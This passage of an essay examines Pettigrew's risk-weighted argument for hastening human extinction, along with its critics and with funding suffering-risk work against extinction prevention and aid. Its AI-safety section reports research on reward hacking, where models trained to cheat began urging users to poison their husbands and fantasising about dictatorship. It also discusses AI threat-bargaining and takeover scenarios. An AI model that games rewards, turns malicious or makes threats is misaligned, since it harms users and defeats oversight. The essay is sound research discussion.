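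Those rules disagree about whether to let humanity go extinct. In the earlier example, vast suffering is worth −1,000, extinction 0 and a good future 1,000. Suppose an added action raises the probability of extinction from 10 to 12 per cent. If vast suffering had a probability of 5 per cent, the action would lower it to about 4.9 per cent, so someone who only wants to make vast suffering as unlikely as possible will prefer the action to doing nothing. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility will prefer it only if vast suffering could be more likely than a good future. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) that risk-weighted expected utility can favour extinction even when a wonderful future is a hundred times as likely as a terrible one.

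### Pettigrew's model

Pettigrew is arguing with longtermists, who think our most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to make that future good. They usually argue that such work has a higher expected value than anything else we could do. He accepts the common practice of valuing outcomes by adding up human pleasure and subtracting human pain, and changes only the rule for choosing what to do. The unit of value is one year of human life filled with extraordinary pleasure.

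| Future | What happens | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | Ten billion people at a time for a billion years, nearly all with wonderful lives | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Mediocre | A long future of middling quality, or a happier but shorter one | 10¹¹ | About 0.99 |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Long and miserable | As many people for as long, nearly all in unremitting pain | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |

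The miserable future might come about if a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else. Longtermists tend to think a happy future is much more likely, because average human welfare has risen greatly over the past thousand years. Pettigrew grants them odds of a hundred to one in favor of the happy future.

The donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. A gift to the Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion, so giving to the Happy Future Fund makes the long miserable future slightly more likely, along with the happy and mediocre ones.

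If the donor maximises expected value, the Happy Future Fund is by far the best choice. A gift to it adds about a billion years of wonderful life on average. Using the same money to save a hundred young children would add about seven thousand years of ordinary life. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation takes away about a billion years.

### How risk aversion reverses the ranking

Under risk-weighted expected utility, how much an outcome counts depends on its probability and where it ranks among the possible outcomes. Pettigrew introduces the idea with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49, but choosing the first seems sensible.

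To calculate the risk-weighted value of an option, we start with its worst outcome and add the possible improvements on it one at a time. For three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the formula is

u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂)

The risk function r turns the probability of doing at least that well into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. Pettigrew uses r(p) = pᵏ. When k is greater than 1, the weight is smaller than the probability, so possible improvements count for less and bad outcomes for more. With k = 1.5, the second reserve is worth 100 × 0.5¹·⁵, or about 35 birds, so Sheila chooses the 49.

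The happy and miserable futures have equal and opposite values, so which matters more depends on their weights. The weight of the happy future is r(10⁻⁵), and that of the miserable future is 1 − r(1 − 10⁻⁷).

| Future | Weight when k = 1 | Weight when k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10⁻⁵ | About 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Long and miserable | 10⁻⁷ | About 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The happy future counts a hundred times as much as the miserable one when k is 1, but the miserable future counts nearly five times as much when k is 1.5. A gift to the Happy Future Fund then gains about 4.8 million units from the happy future and 1.5 million from the mediocre one, but loses about 15 million because the miserable future becomes more likely. The Quiet End Foundation ranks first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. Pettigrew gives this ranking for values of k above 1.5, though with these figures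 the order already switches at about 1.41.

He calls this degree of risk aversion moderate, which seems fair for Sheila's choice, but it drastically discounts small chances of good outcomes. A donor with k = 1.5 treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of the happy future like a chance of about 1 in 32 million, so that future loses more than 99 per cent of its weight, while the weight of the miserable future grows by only half. The reversal therefore comes mostly from neglecting an unlikely good outcome. Someone who is moderately cautious about even chances might not want to discount small ones so heavily.

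Pettigrew does not advise anyone to hasten extinction. His paper challenges longtermists, and he ends it by admitting that he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw. In a shorter version of the argument, *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), he counts himself among those who think we have no obligation to hasten our extinction, and says their task is to find the flaw in the argument.

### How much depends on the numbers

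Pettigrew varied the model's inputs. When k is 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation still ranks above the Happy Future Fund, whatever the initial probability of extinction and for a wide range of assumptions about how much a gift can change that probability.

The result is less secure if a happy future contains goods other than pleasure. Great art and science might make the happy future better, while their absence would not make the miserable future worse. With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks higher once such goods make the happy future somewhat more than two and a half times as valuable, and with k = 1.6, once they make it more than eight times as valuable.

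Critics have also questioned how likely the miserable future is. It may be hard to keep billions of people in constant pain when they could choose to die, and rulers with enough control to prevent suicide could presumably make their subjects happy. But people often keep living through terrible misery because of hope, attachment to others or an instinct to survive, and digital minds might have no way to end their own lives.

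The table keeps Pettigrew's other figures and shows how risk-averse a donor has to be for hastening extinction to come first.

| Probability of the long miserable future | Hastening extinction comes first if k is above |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | About 1.2 |
| 1 in 10 million (Pettigrew's figure) | About 1.4 |
| 1 in 100 million | About 1.9 |
| 1 in a billion | About 230 |

The last figure is so high because a mediocre future is almost certain if humanity survives, and even a very cautious person gives nearly full weight to something almost certain. At one in a billion, the threat of misery is too small to outweigh it. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024), Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. That corresponds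 to a k of about 2.6, so the last row would not apply to any reasonable person.

This offers little reassurance to people who worry about suffering risks. Their argument requires vast suffering to be a realistic possibility, and anyone who puts its probability near 1 per cent thinks it far more likely than Pettigrew does. The better the evidence for their third premise, the less risk-averse someone has to be to favour extinction.

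Giving suffering extra weight has the same effect. In an earlier version of the paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), Pettigrew notes that if pain can be much more intense than pleasure, even someone who maximises expected value might prefer the Quiet End Foundation. With the probabilities in the later version, they would prefer it if the miserable future were more than about a hundred times as bad as the happy one is good.

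One could also treat the argument's conclusion as evidence against the decision theory. Few people would agree to end humanity to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a miserable future when a wonderful one was a hundred times as likely. If risk-weighted expected utility is meant to describe the caution that ordinary people find sensible, this is a serious failure. The theory's defenders can answer that maximising expected value also leads to strange results, such as letting a million people die for a tiny increase in the chance of a billion happy years.

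### Other people's attitudes to risk

Pettigrew also argues that this reasoning may apply even to donors who aren't averse to risk. Decisions about the future of humanity affect a great many people, so perhaps donors should consult those people's attitudes to risk instead of their own.

Pettigrew imagines eight hikers roped together on a dangerous mountain. The leader has to decide whether to go on and can't ask the others. All eight have the same desire to reach the summit and the same dread of injury, but three would turn back and five would take the risk. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that when a choice could harm people, the more cautious among them should have extra influence.

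When we don't know people's attitudes to risk, Buchak's principle requires us to be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Pettigrew considers this too strict, because it would forbid you to take a risk for an acquaintance if there were even a one in a million chance that they would refuse it. He proposes instead that we combine the attitudes of everyone affected, giving more weight to the cautious, and that we do this only when somebody might be harmed. Since most people are averse to risk, the combined attitude might well be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

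Buchak, by contrast, put preventing extinction first in a 2019 lecture that Pettigrew describes, in line with her case for existential insurance. This priority makes sense if extinction is the worst outcome considered, but the same caution can support the opposite policy once the model includes a future worse than extinction.

#### Whether we should defer to them

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If such an attitude is only a person's view of how to pursue their own goals, the rest of us have little reason to share it, unless we are that person's legal proxy or elected representative. They think a more natural explanation of the hiking case is that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious danger without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky operation that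 a patient has agreed to without finding out how cautious the patient is.

Suppose instead that people's attitudes to risk reflect what is good for them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe two policies for two people, Ann and Bob, both cautious in a way Buchak's theory allows.

| Policy | 1% chance | Another 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann: small benefit. Bob: large benefit | Ann: small benefit. Bob: nothing | Ann: small benefit. Bob: nothing |
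| Second | Ann: large benefit. Bob: small benefit | Ann: nothing. Bob: small benefit | Ann: small benefit. Bob: nothing |

Ann prefers the first policy because it guarantees her something. Bob also prefers it, because he will probably get nothing under either policy and would rather have a 1 per cent chance of the large benefit than a 2 per cent chance of the small one. Yet in every column the two policies provide the same benefits, only to different people, so an impartial policy-maker seems to have no reason to prefer either.

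Mogensen uses a similar example to argue that respecting people's attitudes requires a different calculation from Pettigrew's. To respect Ann and Bob, we would work out how good each policy is for each of them, given their attitudes, and then add up the results. This favours the first policy. Pettigrew adds up everyone's welfare in each possible future first and then applies a single attitude to the totals, which makes the two policies equal.

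The more respectful calculation doesn't work for extinction. Most of the people in the long happy future would never exist in any of the other futures. We can't work out how good a gamble is for someone who doesn't exist in some of its outcomes, so we have no individual values to add up. Mogensen concludes that a plausible ideal of respect for other people's attitudes may be irrelevant to choices about the long-run future.

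Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find another difficulty with people who don't yet exist. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties, who will be cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who will love risk and is certain to be merely satisfied. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice, since caution favors the certain outcome and love of risk favors the gamble.

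She could avoid the contradiction by using the attitudes of the child who would exist if she took an option to judge that option. But then she might have to move to a city centre even though living there would make her child's life slightly worse, because a child who grew up there would love risk and so rate an uncertain life more highly.

Pettigrew anticipated some of this problem, and suggested that we should at least refuse a gamble if every population that might exist would want us to refuse it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this condition is unlikely to hold. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), a reply to Mogensen, Pettigrew argues that utilitarians face a similar problem before attitudes to risk come up, because rational people can differ in their beliefs. That makes the problem more general, but leaves open how to consult people who may never exist. A risk-averse donor still has to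 answer Pettigrew's original argument, but the case for imposing such caution on everyone else is weak.

### Extinction need not leave an empty world

In the model, the extinction future has a value close to zero because it contains only another century of mediocre human life. When Pettigrew considers counting the welfare of AI systems too, he assumes that few of them would exist in that future. This is reasonable if an asteroid or a virus kills everyone soon, but less reasonable if an AI does, because the AI would probably still exist afterwards.

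An AI that wiped out humanity might then create huge numbers of suffering workers, or torture minds to carry out a threat against another AI, with no humans left to object. That future would include both human extinction and vast suffering. If the AI had no use for minds that can feel, it might instead leave nothing sentient behind.

Making a kind of extinction more likely reduces the risk of vast suffering only if such suffering is less likely after that extinction than if humanity survives. In Pettigrew's model, the chance of the long miserable future is about 1 in 10 million if humanity survives. If even 1 in a million AI-caused extinctions led to something equally bad, making an AI-caused extinction more likely would increase the risk of such suffering.

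The objection therefore applies more strongly to some ways of preventing extinction than to others. Preventing a pandemic preserves a civilisation that might later cause vast suffering, whereas preventing an AI from killing everyone might remove one of the main ways such suffering could begin. But efforts to prevent this could also make vast suffering more likely, since an AI that people tried and narrowly failed to give good values might cause more suffering than an indifferent one.

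#### No quiet end

The Quiet End Foundation and its method are both imaginary. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, expects the movement to fail because it would need everyone on Earth to comply. They think any realistic attempt would involve things like war, severe climate change or reckless AI development, all of which would also raise the risk of a long, miserable future. Survivors of a failed attempt could live in a poorer and more violent world, with less of the international cooperation needed to improve it.

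Knutsson describes conflict as perhaps the most prominent risk factor for suffering risks, especially an escalating war between global powers with advanced technology. So someone who mainly wants to prevent vast suffering has a strong reason to oppose violence, even if they believe a peaceful extinction would be better than survival.

### Improving the future instead of ending it

A donor who fears the long miserable future can also try to prevent it directly, for instance by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh observe that for any given reduction in the probability of misery, it is better to shift that probability to happy or middling futures than to extinction. This holds whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

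On Pettigrew's figures, extinction is an inefficient way to prevent misery. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises the probability of extinction by one in a hundred thousand, but it lowers the probability of the long miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A charity that moved that one trillionth of probability from the miserable future to the mediocre one wouldn't have to kill anyone, and it would do better than the Quiet End Foundation at any value of k above zero.

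Pettigrew considers efforts to improve the future, but assumes that both charities make them. With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon moves ahead as these efforts become more effective. With k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until the efforts make the miserable future nearly five times less likely relative to the mediocre one, and with k = 2 even a ninefold improvement isn't enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead. This is a fair comparison between two charities that each pursue two aims, but a donor who wants to improve the future can fund that work alone, without supporting either charity.

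The direct approach might still fail, because threats such as totalitarianism can return. A civilisation that lasts a billion years would have to keep preventing them, while extinction only has to happen once. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge this objection and reply mainly that real attempts to cause extinction would make those threats worse.

#### Staying alive to help others

Humanity might also be able to prevent suffering elsewhere. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets, ours and another where a civilisation will arise. There is a 30 per cent chance that every civilisation becomes a dystopia and a 70 per cent chance that every one becomes a utopia. Humanity can go extinct now, or it can wait for a technology that has a 50 per cent chance of letting it prevent the other civilisation from arising, and then go extinct.

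Someone who wants to minimise suffering should wait, because waiting reduces the chance of a dystopia on the other planet from 30 to 15 per cent. Yet if a dystopia is worth −100 and a utopia 100, a donor who uses risk-weighted expected utility with k = 2 values immediate extinction at −2 and waiting at −15.5. This is because waiting also makes a utopia less likely, and the weight given to a utopia falls by more than the weight given to a dystopia. Avoiding great risks and avoiding great suffering are therefore different aims, and a person concerned with suffering can reject the advice that humanity go extinct at once.

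### Preventing extinction without raising the risk of suffering

People who fear vast suffering might object to some ways of preventing extinction, even if nobody should hasten it. Knutsson holds that we should generally limit extinction prevention to measures that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least don't increase it.

Knutsson's reason is about what we may do to other people, and doesn't depend on maximin. Driving a badly injured person to hospital faster than usual seems justified if it saves them from chronic pain, even though it slightly endangers pedestrians. It would not be justified to drive like that only to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls a gain like more intense pleasure a "pure benefit" because it doesn't reduce anything bad, and he thinks it especially wrong to impose a risk of great harm on people for the sake of someone else's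 pure benefit.

Ensuring that happy people will exist in the far future may not be a pure benefit, because the people who would suffer in a bad future are probably not the ones who would be happy in a good one, and none of them can consent. Knutsson also finds it somewhat selfish for a group to try to secure its own survival if doing so puts future beings at greater risk.

Preventing a deadly pandemic is harder to reconcile with this account, because it saves billions of people from an early death. But anything that saves humanity also makes a long miserable future possible, so a strict reading of his limit could rule out almost all extinction prevention, including vaccines. The word "generally" allows some exceptions, but he doesn't say how small an increase in the risk of suffering we may accept to save billions of lives. Many donors would accept a 1 in 10 million chance of misery.

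The limit is more useful for choosing between projects. Knutsson favours AI safety measures that guard against both extinction and suffering, and the prevention of great wars, which threaten human survival and raise the risk of vast suffering. By contrast, Pettigrew warns that some safety research could help dangerous people, because researchers who imagine a technology's most devastating uses in order to prevent them might produce a blueprint for carrying them out.

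Declining to fund a project is also morally different from acting to bring about the disaster it would prevent. In a draft paper, Knutsson (2022) considers people who think extinction would be less bad than continued existence. He defends only moderate acts on their part, such as spending money on preventing terrible suffering instead of on colonising space. A donor could act this way and leave extinction prevention to others without doing anything to make extinction more likely.

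### Moral uncertainty and cooperation

A person can find it plausible that nothing makes up for extreme suffering and still suspect that this view is wrong. If it is wrong, ending humanity could destroy an enormous amount of value, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. If humanity survives, people have time to learn more about what their future would be worth. Waiting is also dangerous, because a cruel regime or AI might gain permanent control, but that is a reason to work to prevent this while continuing to think.

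Another reason to avoid anything that looks like support for extinction is that work on suffering risks depends on cooperation from AI developers, governments and other donors. Few of them would help a movement that wanted humanity to end. In the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), the commenter OscarD suggested that preventing extinction would attract a broader coalition than trying to change the long-term course of the future. People who want to reduce suffering could join that coalition where the two aims overlap and ask for safeguards against the worst outcomes in return.

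Someone who reasons only from the worst case can use only some of these replies. Three of them give reasons to think that pursuing extinction could make vast suffering more likely: AI might survive us, violence leads to further suffering, and reducing suffering requires allies. But such a person can't appeal to the concern that a moral mistake could lose us a good future, because that concern gives weight to outcomes other than the worst.

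A follower of strict maximin would still press the imaginary button, which always works and leaves no AI behind. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh likewise allow that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were our only options, but they insist that we have others. To refuse to press the button, a follower of maximin would need a separate principle, such as a ban on killing people without their consent. Most people already accept a principle like that, but it doesn't follow from maximin, so it would have to override maximin.

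## Suffering-risk work compared with extinction prevention and aid

Anyone who wants to prevent vast suffering without ending humanity needs practical work to fund. The argument's fifth premise holds only if that work improves the worst case more than extinction prevention or aid would. The table lists the main measures researchers have proposed and the routes to vast suffering the measures could block.

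| Measure | Route it could block | Effect on vast suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI to avoid the worst failures first | Cruel aims and near misses | Less likely |
| Better bargaining between AI systems | Threats | Less severe, and perhaps less likely |
| Keeping cruel people from power | Cruelty with lasting power | Less likely |
| Concern and legal protection for sentient AI | Suffering as a by-product | Less likely, and less severe if protection is partial |
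| International cooperation | Threats and cruelty with lasting power | Less likely |

Under strict maximin, a measure has value only if it makes the worst possible outcome less severe, so most of these measures would have none. They matter mainly to donors who also care how likely vast suffering is.

### Safer AI systems

Developers who can't make an AI trustworthy in every way might still make it unlikely to become cruel. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, studies how language models acquire traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, and how to prevent this.

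One of its techniques, inoculation prompting, is covered in the papers on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. Suppose researchers want to teach a model to write in capital letters, but all their training examples are also in Spanish. Ordinary training teaches both habits. If the researchers add an instruction to speak Spanish to every example and remove it after training, the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training changes the model's general habits less. The technique also reduced the broadly malicious behavior that models can acquire from narrow training on bad examples.

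After this training, instructions similar to the one used can still bring out the unwanted trait, and the wanted trait may become weaker. In 2026, researchers working with the Center reduced both problems by pairing clearly safe examples with varied ordinary instructions instead.

These methods matter because training that looks harmless can produce malice. In *School of Reward Hacks*, another paper listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, researchers trained models on over a thousand examples of cheating at small tasks, such as writing a poem to exploit a flaw in the scoring. After this training, GPT-4.1 also produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

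Inoculation would not stop someone who wanted a cruel AI from creating one, and it does little to prevent near misses. A near miss can happen only if the AI's goals involve suffering, so one precaution is to give powerful systems limited goals, such as running a power grid, instead of the goal of maximising happiness.

### Less destructive bargaining

In experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, AI agents learned to treat a threat to burn money like a threat of real harm. This work belongs to research on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with.

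*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands 50 per cent and the other 80 per cent, so the talks fail and the second AI sets off a doomsday device. In a second version, each AI makes the same demand but adds an instruction to fight for control without the device if the talks fail and the other AI has a matching instruction. Both do better in this version, and neither has to accept a smaller share or agree on what would be fair.

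Agents may demand more once failure harms them less, as a driver with good insurance may take less care. Suppose a failed negotiation does 100 units of harm and one negotiation in ten fails, so the expected harm is 10. If the new method cuts the harm of failure to 20 but six negotiations in ten then fail, the expected harm rises to 12. Strict maximin would still favour the method, because it considers only how bad a failure can be. A sensible agent might take part only if doing so gave the other side no reason to raise its demands, but researchers have not settled how to state that condition exactly.

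The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but worries that people will accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could no longer get permission to adopt a harmless target for threats. So the research is worth funding only to the extent that AIs would otherwise fail to adopt these methods, or adopt them too late.

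### People, laws and agreements

To keep cruel people from gaining control of AI, DiGiovanni recommends that AI companies protect their systems against hackers and put stronger checks on their own leaders. Other proposals would change political systems to stop people with malevolent traits from rising to power. Knutsson also mentions a much more speculative idea, genetic enhancement to make such traits rarer.

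Legal protection for sentient AI would address the most credible of the scenarios, suffering among AI workers. Governments could decide what protection these AIs should have before companies depend on their labour. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends working out what rights, if any, AIs should have, and delaying decisions about who governs space. The Center on Long-Term Risk currently works mostly on malicious AI and bargaining, so a donor who worries mainly about AI workers might do better to fund another organisation.

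International cooperation could slow the race to build advanced AI. As DiGiovanni points out, developers in a race have little reason to adopt safeguards that protect against rare disasters but don't improve a system's ordinary performance. Cooperation between companies could also give their AIs compatible approaches to bargaining, so that separately trained systems would be less likely to fail to reach a deal.

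### Who does the work

Few people work on suffering risks full time. The Center on Long-Term Risk had 17 employees in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's entry for the charity. It spent £2.36 million that year, up from £1.72 million in 2022, while its income fell from £3.38 million to £2.31 million over the same period. Its funders include individuals and institutions such as Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving, according to its *About us* page.

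In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk lost an executive director and a research director, and asked donors for $400,000 towards its 2026 budget. It took part in the research that first showed how narrow training can make models malicious. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that it had eight research fellows that summer, twice as many as the year before. It had published its bargaining agenda in April and begun testing whether AI models endorse commitments that would rule out safer ways of bargaining. But it had "very limited capacity" for this work, and set up a four-week course to find more people who could do it.

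The Center for Reducing Suffering is smaller and relies entirely on individual donors. Its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) sought $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff. The center publishes research on ethics and suffering risks and runs an introductory fellowship. Its *Strategic plan* warns against focusing too narrowly on one scenario, such as a rapid takeover by a single AI.

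Some larger organisations do related work as part of broader programmes. Forethought sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) to study coups that use AI, digital rights and the governance of space. Rethink Priorities had a core budget of $7.5 million for many causes in 2026 and planned new work on digital minds.

### The case for funding it

The argument that this work is tractable comes mostly from people who do it. DiGiovanni, who leads the Center's bargaining research, gives several reasons to expect extra money to achieve a lot. Hardly anyone works on suffering risks, so the best opportunities may still be available. Another $4 million would double a field that spends $4 million a year but enlarge a $400 million field by only 1 per cent.

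DiGiovanni also thinks that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than making AI share human values. Many researchers doubt that anyone can reduce the chance of misaligned AI nearly to zero, but preventing an AI from torturing minds to carry out a threat might require control over only a few of its tendencies. If the danger comes from a cruel human, we know more about how humans behave than about how a superhuman AI would.

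This case depends on being able to influence the worst behaviour of an AI we have otherwise failed to control. Inoculation prompting offers some support, since it can remove malice without making a model reliable in every other way. But that evidence comes from today's models, which researchers can retrain whenever they like. An AI powerful enough to cause vast suffering might change its own goals, or learn new ones from unplanned experience.

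It is also hard to measure how neglected suffering-risk work is. Many people try to reduce political polarisation without having heard of suffering risks, and DiGiovanni acknowledges that their work may help to prevent these risks. AI companies also already want to avoid malicious models. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, researchers at Anthropic studied inoculation prompting at about the same time and found that it prevented the misalignment that arises when models learn to cheat. This suggests that the technique works, but also that somebody might have developed it without any donations to prevent suffering.

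So a donor needs to find problems that a small group can solve but nobody else would solve in time. Bargaining between AIs probably fits this description better than malicious personas do, because a company loses customers if its chatbot abuses them but has little commercial reason to plan for blackmail between superhuman systems.

### Little feedback and some risk of harm

Nobody can compare futures with and without research on suffering risks. Researchers therefore have to measure substitutes, such as how often a model gives malicious answers, and guess what a lower rate implies about much more powerful systems.

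Even the substitutes can mislead, since a model may appear to have lost a bad trait when the test prompt merely differs from the training prompts. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk examined seven experimental set-ups and found that this effect can distort results on inoculation prompting. When they reworded the training prompts to correct for it, the good trait carried over better to the test, but so did the bad one. Outsiders have even less evidence for judging the Center's broader strategy, because much of its research on strategy is not public.

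Suffering-risk work could also make things worse. DiGiovanni thinks aligning AI with human intentions is unlikely to reduce suffering risks reliably, because an obedient AI would also obey a cruel owner, and an attempt to give AI good values could narrowly fail in a way that causes great suffering (a "near miss"). Widening moral concern is risky too. People who learn to value digital minds may create far more of them, some with miserable lives, and an AI that cares about more kinds of beings could harm more kinds if its training went wrong.

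Publicity might encourage threats. In the earlier example of two AIs, committing to a threat was worthwhile only if the other AI had more than a 1 in 11 chance of giving in. A movement that announced it would give up almost anything to prevent vast suffering could raise that chance enough to make the threat worthwhile. The movement could reduce this danger by also supporting firm policies against giving in, although such policies have their own risks.

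DiGiovanni responds to the general problem of prediction by looking for near-term choices that may be hard to reverse. Someone who campaigns for laws on digital minds before companies build such minds needs to predict only whether the laws will last and help, rather than a million years of history. This makes the task more manageable, but it doesn't show that any existing project has made vast suffering less likely. The practical half of the fifth premise is so far a reasonable but unconfirmed hope.

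### Comparison with extinction prevention

Some work reduces the risks of both extinction and vast suffering, such as preventing a takeover by an AI that might kill everyone and then cause vast suffering. Other projects reduce one risk but do little about the other, or even increase it.

| Work | Risk of extinction | Risk of vast suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing an AI takeover | Lower | Probably lower, apart from near misses and cruel owners |
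| Preventing war between great powers | Lower | Lower |
| Vaccines against a deadly pandemic | Lower | Slightly higher, because civilisation survives |
| Shelters for a few survivors | Lower | Higher, if a damaged civilisation is more dangerous |
| Safer bargaining between AIs | Perhaps slightly lower | Lower |
| Legal protection for sentient AI | Little change | Probably lower |

Of the ways to prevent extinction, shelters are the hardest to reconcile with reducing suffering risks. Suppose a pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. A vaccine would stop it, while a shelter would let a few hundred people survive and rebuild. Suppose also that the probability of vast suffering is 1 per cent in an undamaged civilisation and 2 per cent in a rebuilt one, where people might be poorer and more violent. The vaccine then raises the overall probability of vast suffering by 1 in 100,000,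 and the shelter raises it by 1 in 50,000. But the vaccine also saves eight billion people, while the shelter saves only a few hundred. The case for the shelter therefore rests almost entirely on the value of future lives, about which people who give priority to suffering tend to disagree with everyone else. The 2 per cent is a guess, and survivors might instead be more careful.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives another example of conflict. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would lock in more authoritarian control and so make the future 5 per cent less valuable. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we avoid one. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, its total effect is

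(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

The first part comes from preventing catastrophe, and the second from improving the futures in which none occurs. If K₀ is 1, the world government gains 0.01 and loses 0.05, so it does more harm than good. Someone worried about cruel rulers has a further reason to oppose it, since irreversible authoritarian control would give such a ruler lasting power.

This formula gives every catastrophe a value of zero, so it leaves out the main purpose of suffering-risk reduction. If catastrophes have an average value C, which an action changes from C₀ to C₁, the total becomes

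(P₁ − P₀)(K₀ − C₀) + P₁(K₁ − K₀) + (1 − P₁)(C₁ − C₀)

Work on suffering risks mostly makes catastrophes less bad on average. Suppose a good future is worth 1,000, extinction 0 and vast suffering −1,000, and that one catastrophe in ten involves vast suffering while the rest are extinctions. The average catastrophe is then worth −100. Halving the share that involves vast suffering raises this to −50. If the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent, that improvement is worth 5, while lowering the probability to 9 per cent is worth 11. But if the probability is 50 per cent, the same improvement is worth 25, while lowering the probability by one percentage point is still worth 11.

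The more pessimistic someone is about preventing an AI catastrophe, the stronger their reason to make such catastrophes less terrible. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well should usually prefer to make that outcome even more likely, unless they give suffering much more weight. In both cases, the comparison depends on how much the same money would achieve in each field, which nobody has measured.

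Survival would give humanity time to correct its moral mistakes, but DiGiovanni points out that vast suffering would also tend to occur in futures where humans had lost control. Preserving the ability to choose is therefore a reason to prevent both extinction and vast suffering.

### Comparison with aid

The benefits of aid are much easier to measure. Buchak quotes 2022 estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation protected one more person for every $2.50 to $3.06 and prevented one more death for every $2,676 to $7,458. Preventing a death costs much more because most people who receive a mosquito net would have survived without one. As Buchak notes, these estimates rely partly on averages and best guesses, and nets may have indirect effects that nobody has counted. Costs may also have changed since 2022.

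At those prices, the roughly $3 million that the Center on Long-Term Risk spent in 2024 could have prevented about 400 to 1,100 deaths. If vast suffering were as bad as the deaths of eight billion people, the Center would have had to lower the probability of such suffering by between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 7 million to do as much good as the nets. If it were a thousand times worse, a thousandth of this reduction would be enough. These changes are tiny, so the research could easily be worth more than the nets, but nobody can tell whether it achieved even the smallest of them.

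No one knows how aid affects the worst future. Healthier and richer countries might be more stable and cooperate better, but they might also speed up the development of dangerous technologies or use their wealth in ways that harm animals or digital minds. Knutsson suggests that less poverty and oppression now may lead to less dangerous conflicts later.

Some aid carries less risk than the rest. Knutsson distinguishes measures that change who will exist from those that only improve the lives of people and animals who would exist anyway. A child saved from malaria may have children, and all of them may help or harm others in ways nobody can foresee. Relieving an older person's chronic joint pain or preventing a painful but non-lethal disease among wild animals changes much less. Knutsson concludes that people can reduce a good deal of present suffering while creating little risk for anyone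 else.

This means that someone who is afraid of making the far future worse can still do substantial good today, though it doesn't make pain relief more important than saving children. Knutsson also thinks that empathy for people in front of us allows a strong focus on suffering risks, but that considerable resources should go to suffering happening now. He suggests looking for work that serves both aims, such as helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences, which would relieve suffering now and might discourage further wars.

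*Bracketing Cluelessness*, by DiGiovanni and three other researchers, offers a different argument for aid. The paper, which is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list for 2025, develops the idea that we should set aside effects we know nothing about. In one version, we ignore everyone for whom we can't tell which action would be best, and choose whatever is best for the rest. A malaria net clearly benefits the children who sleep under it. If we have no idea whether the net or a research grant would be better for beings in the distant future, we leave those beings out and buy the net.

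The paper concludes that bracketing favours near-term causes. Its main drawback is that it can rank options in a circle, so that A is better than B, B than C, and C than A. It is also almost the reverse of maximin, which bases the choice on the worst-off possible victims even when we know very little about how to help them. Bracketing leaves those victims out of the decision because we know so little about how to help them.

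### Dividing the money

A cautious donor might want to support several causes. Buchak considers someone with $200 to give to two charities. Each $100 will do either one or two units of good, depending on how well the charity's approach works. Suppose each approach has an even chance of working well, independently of the other. The table gives the expected gain and the risk-weighted gain for a donor who uses the risk function r(p) = p².

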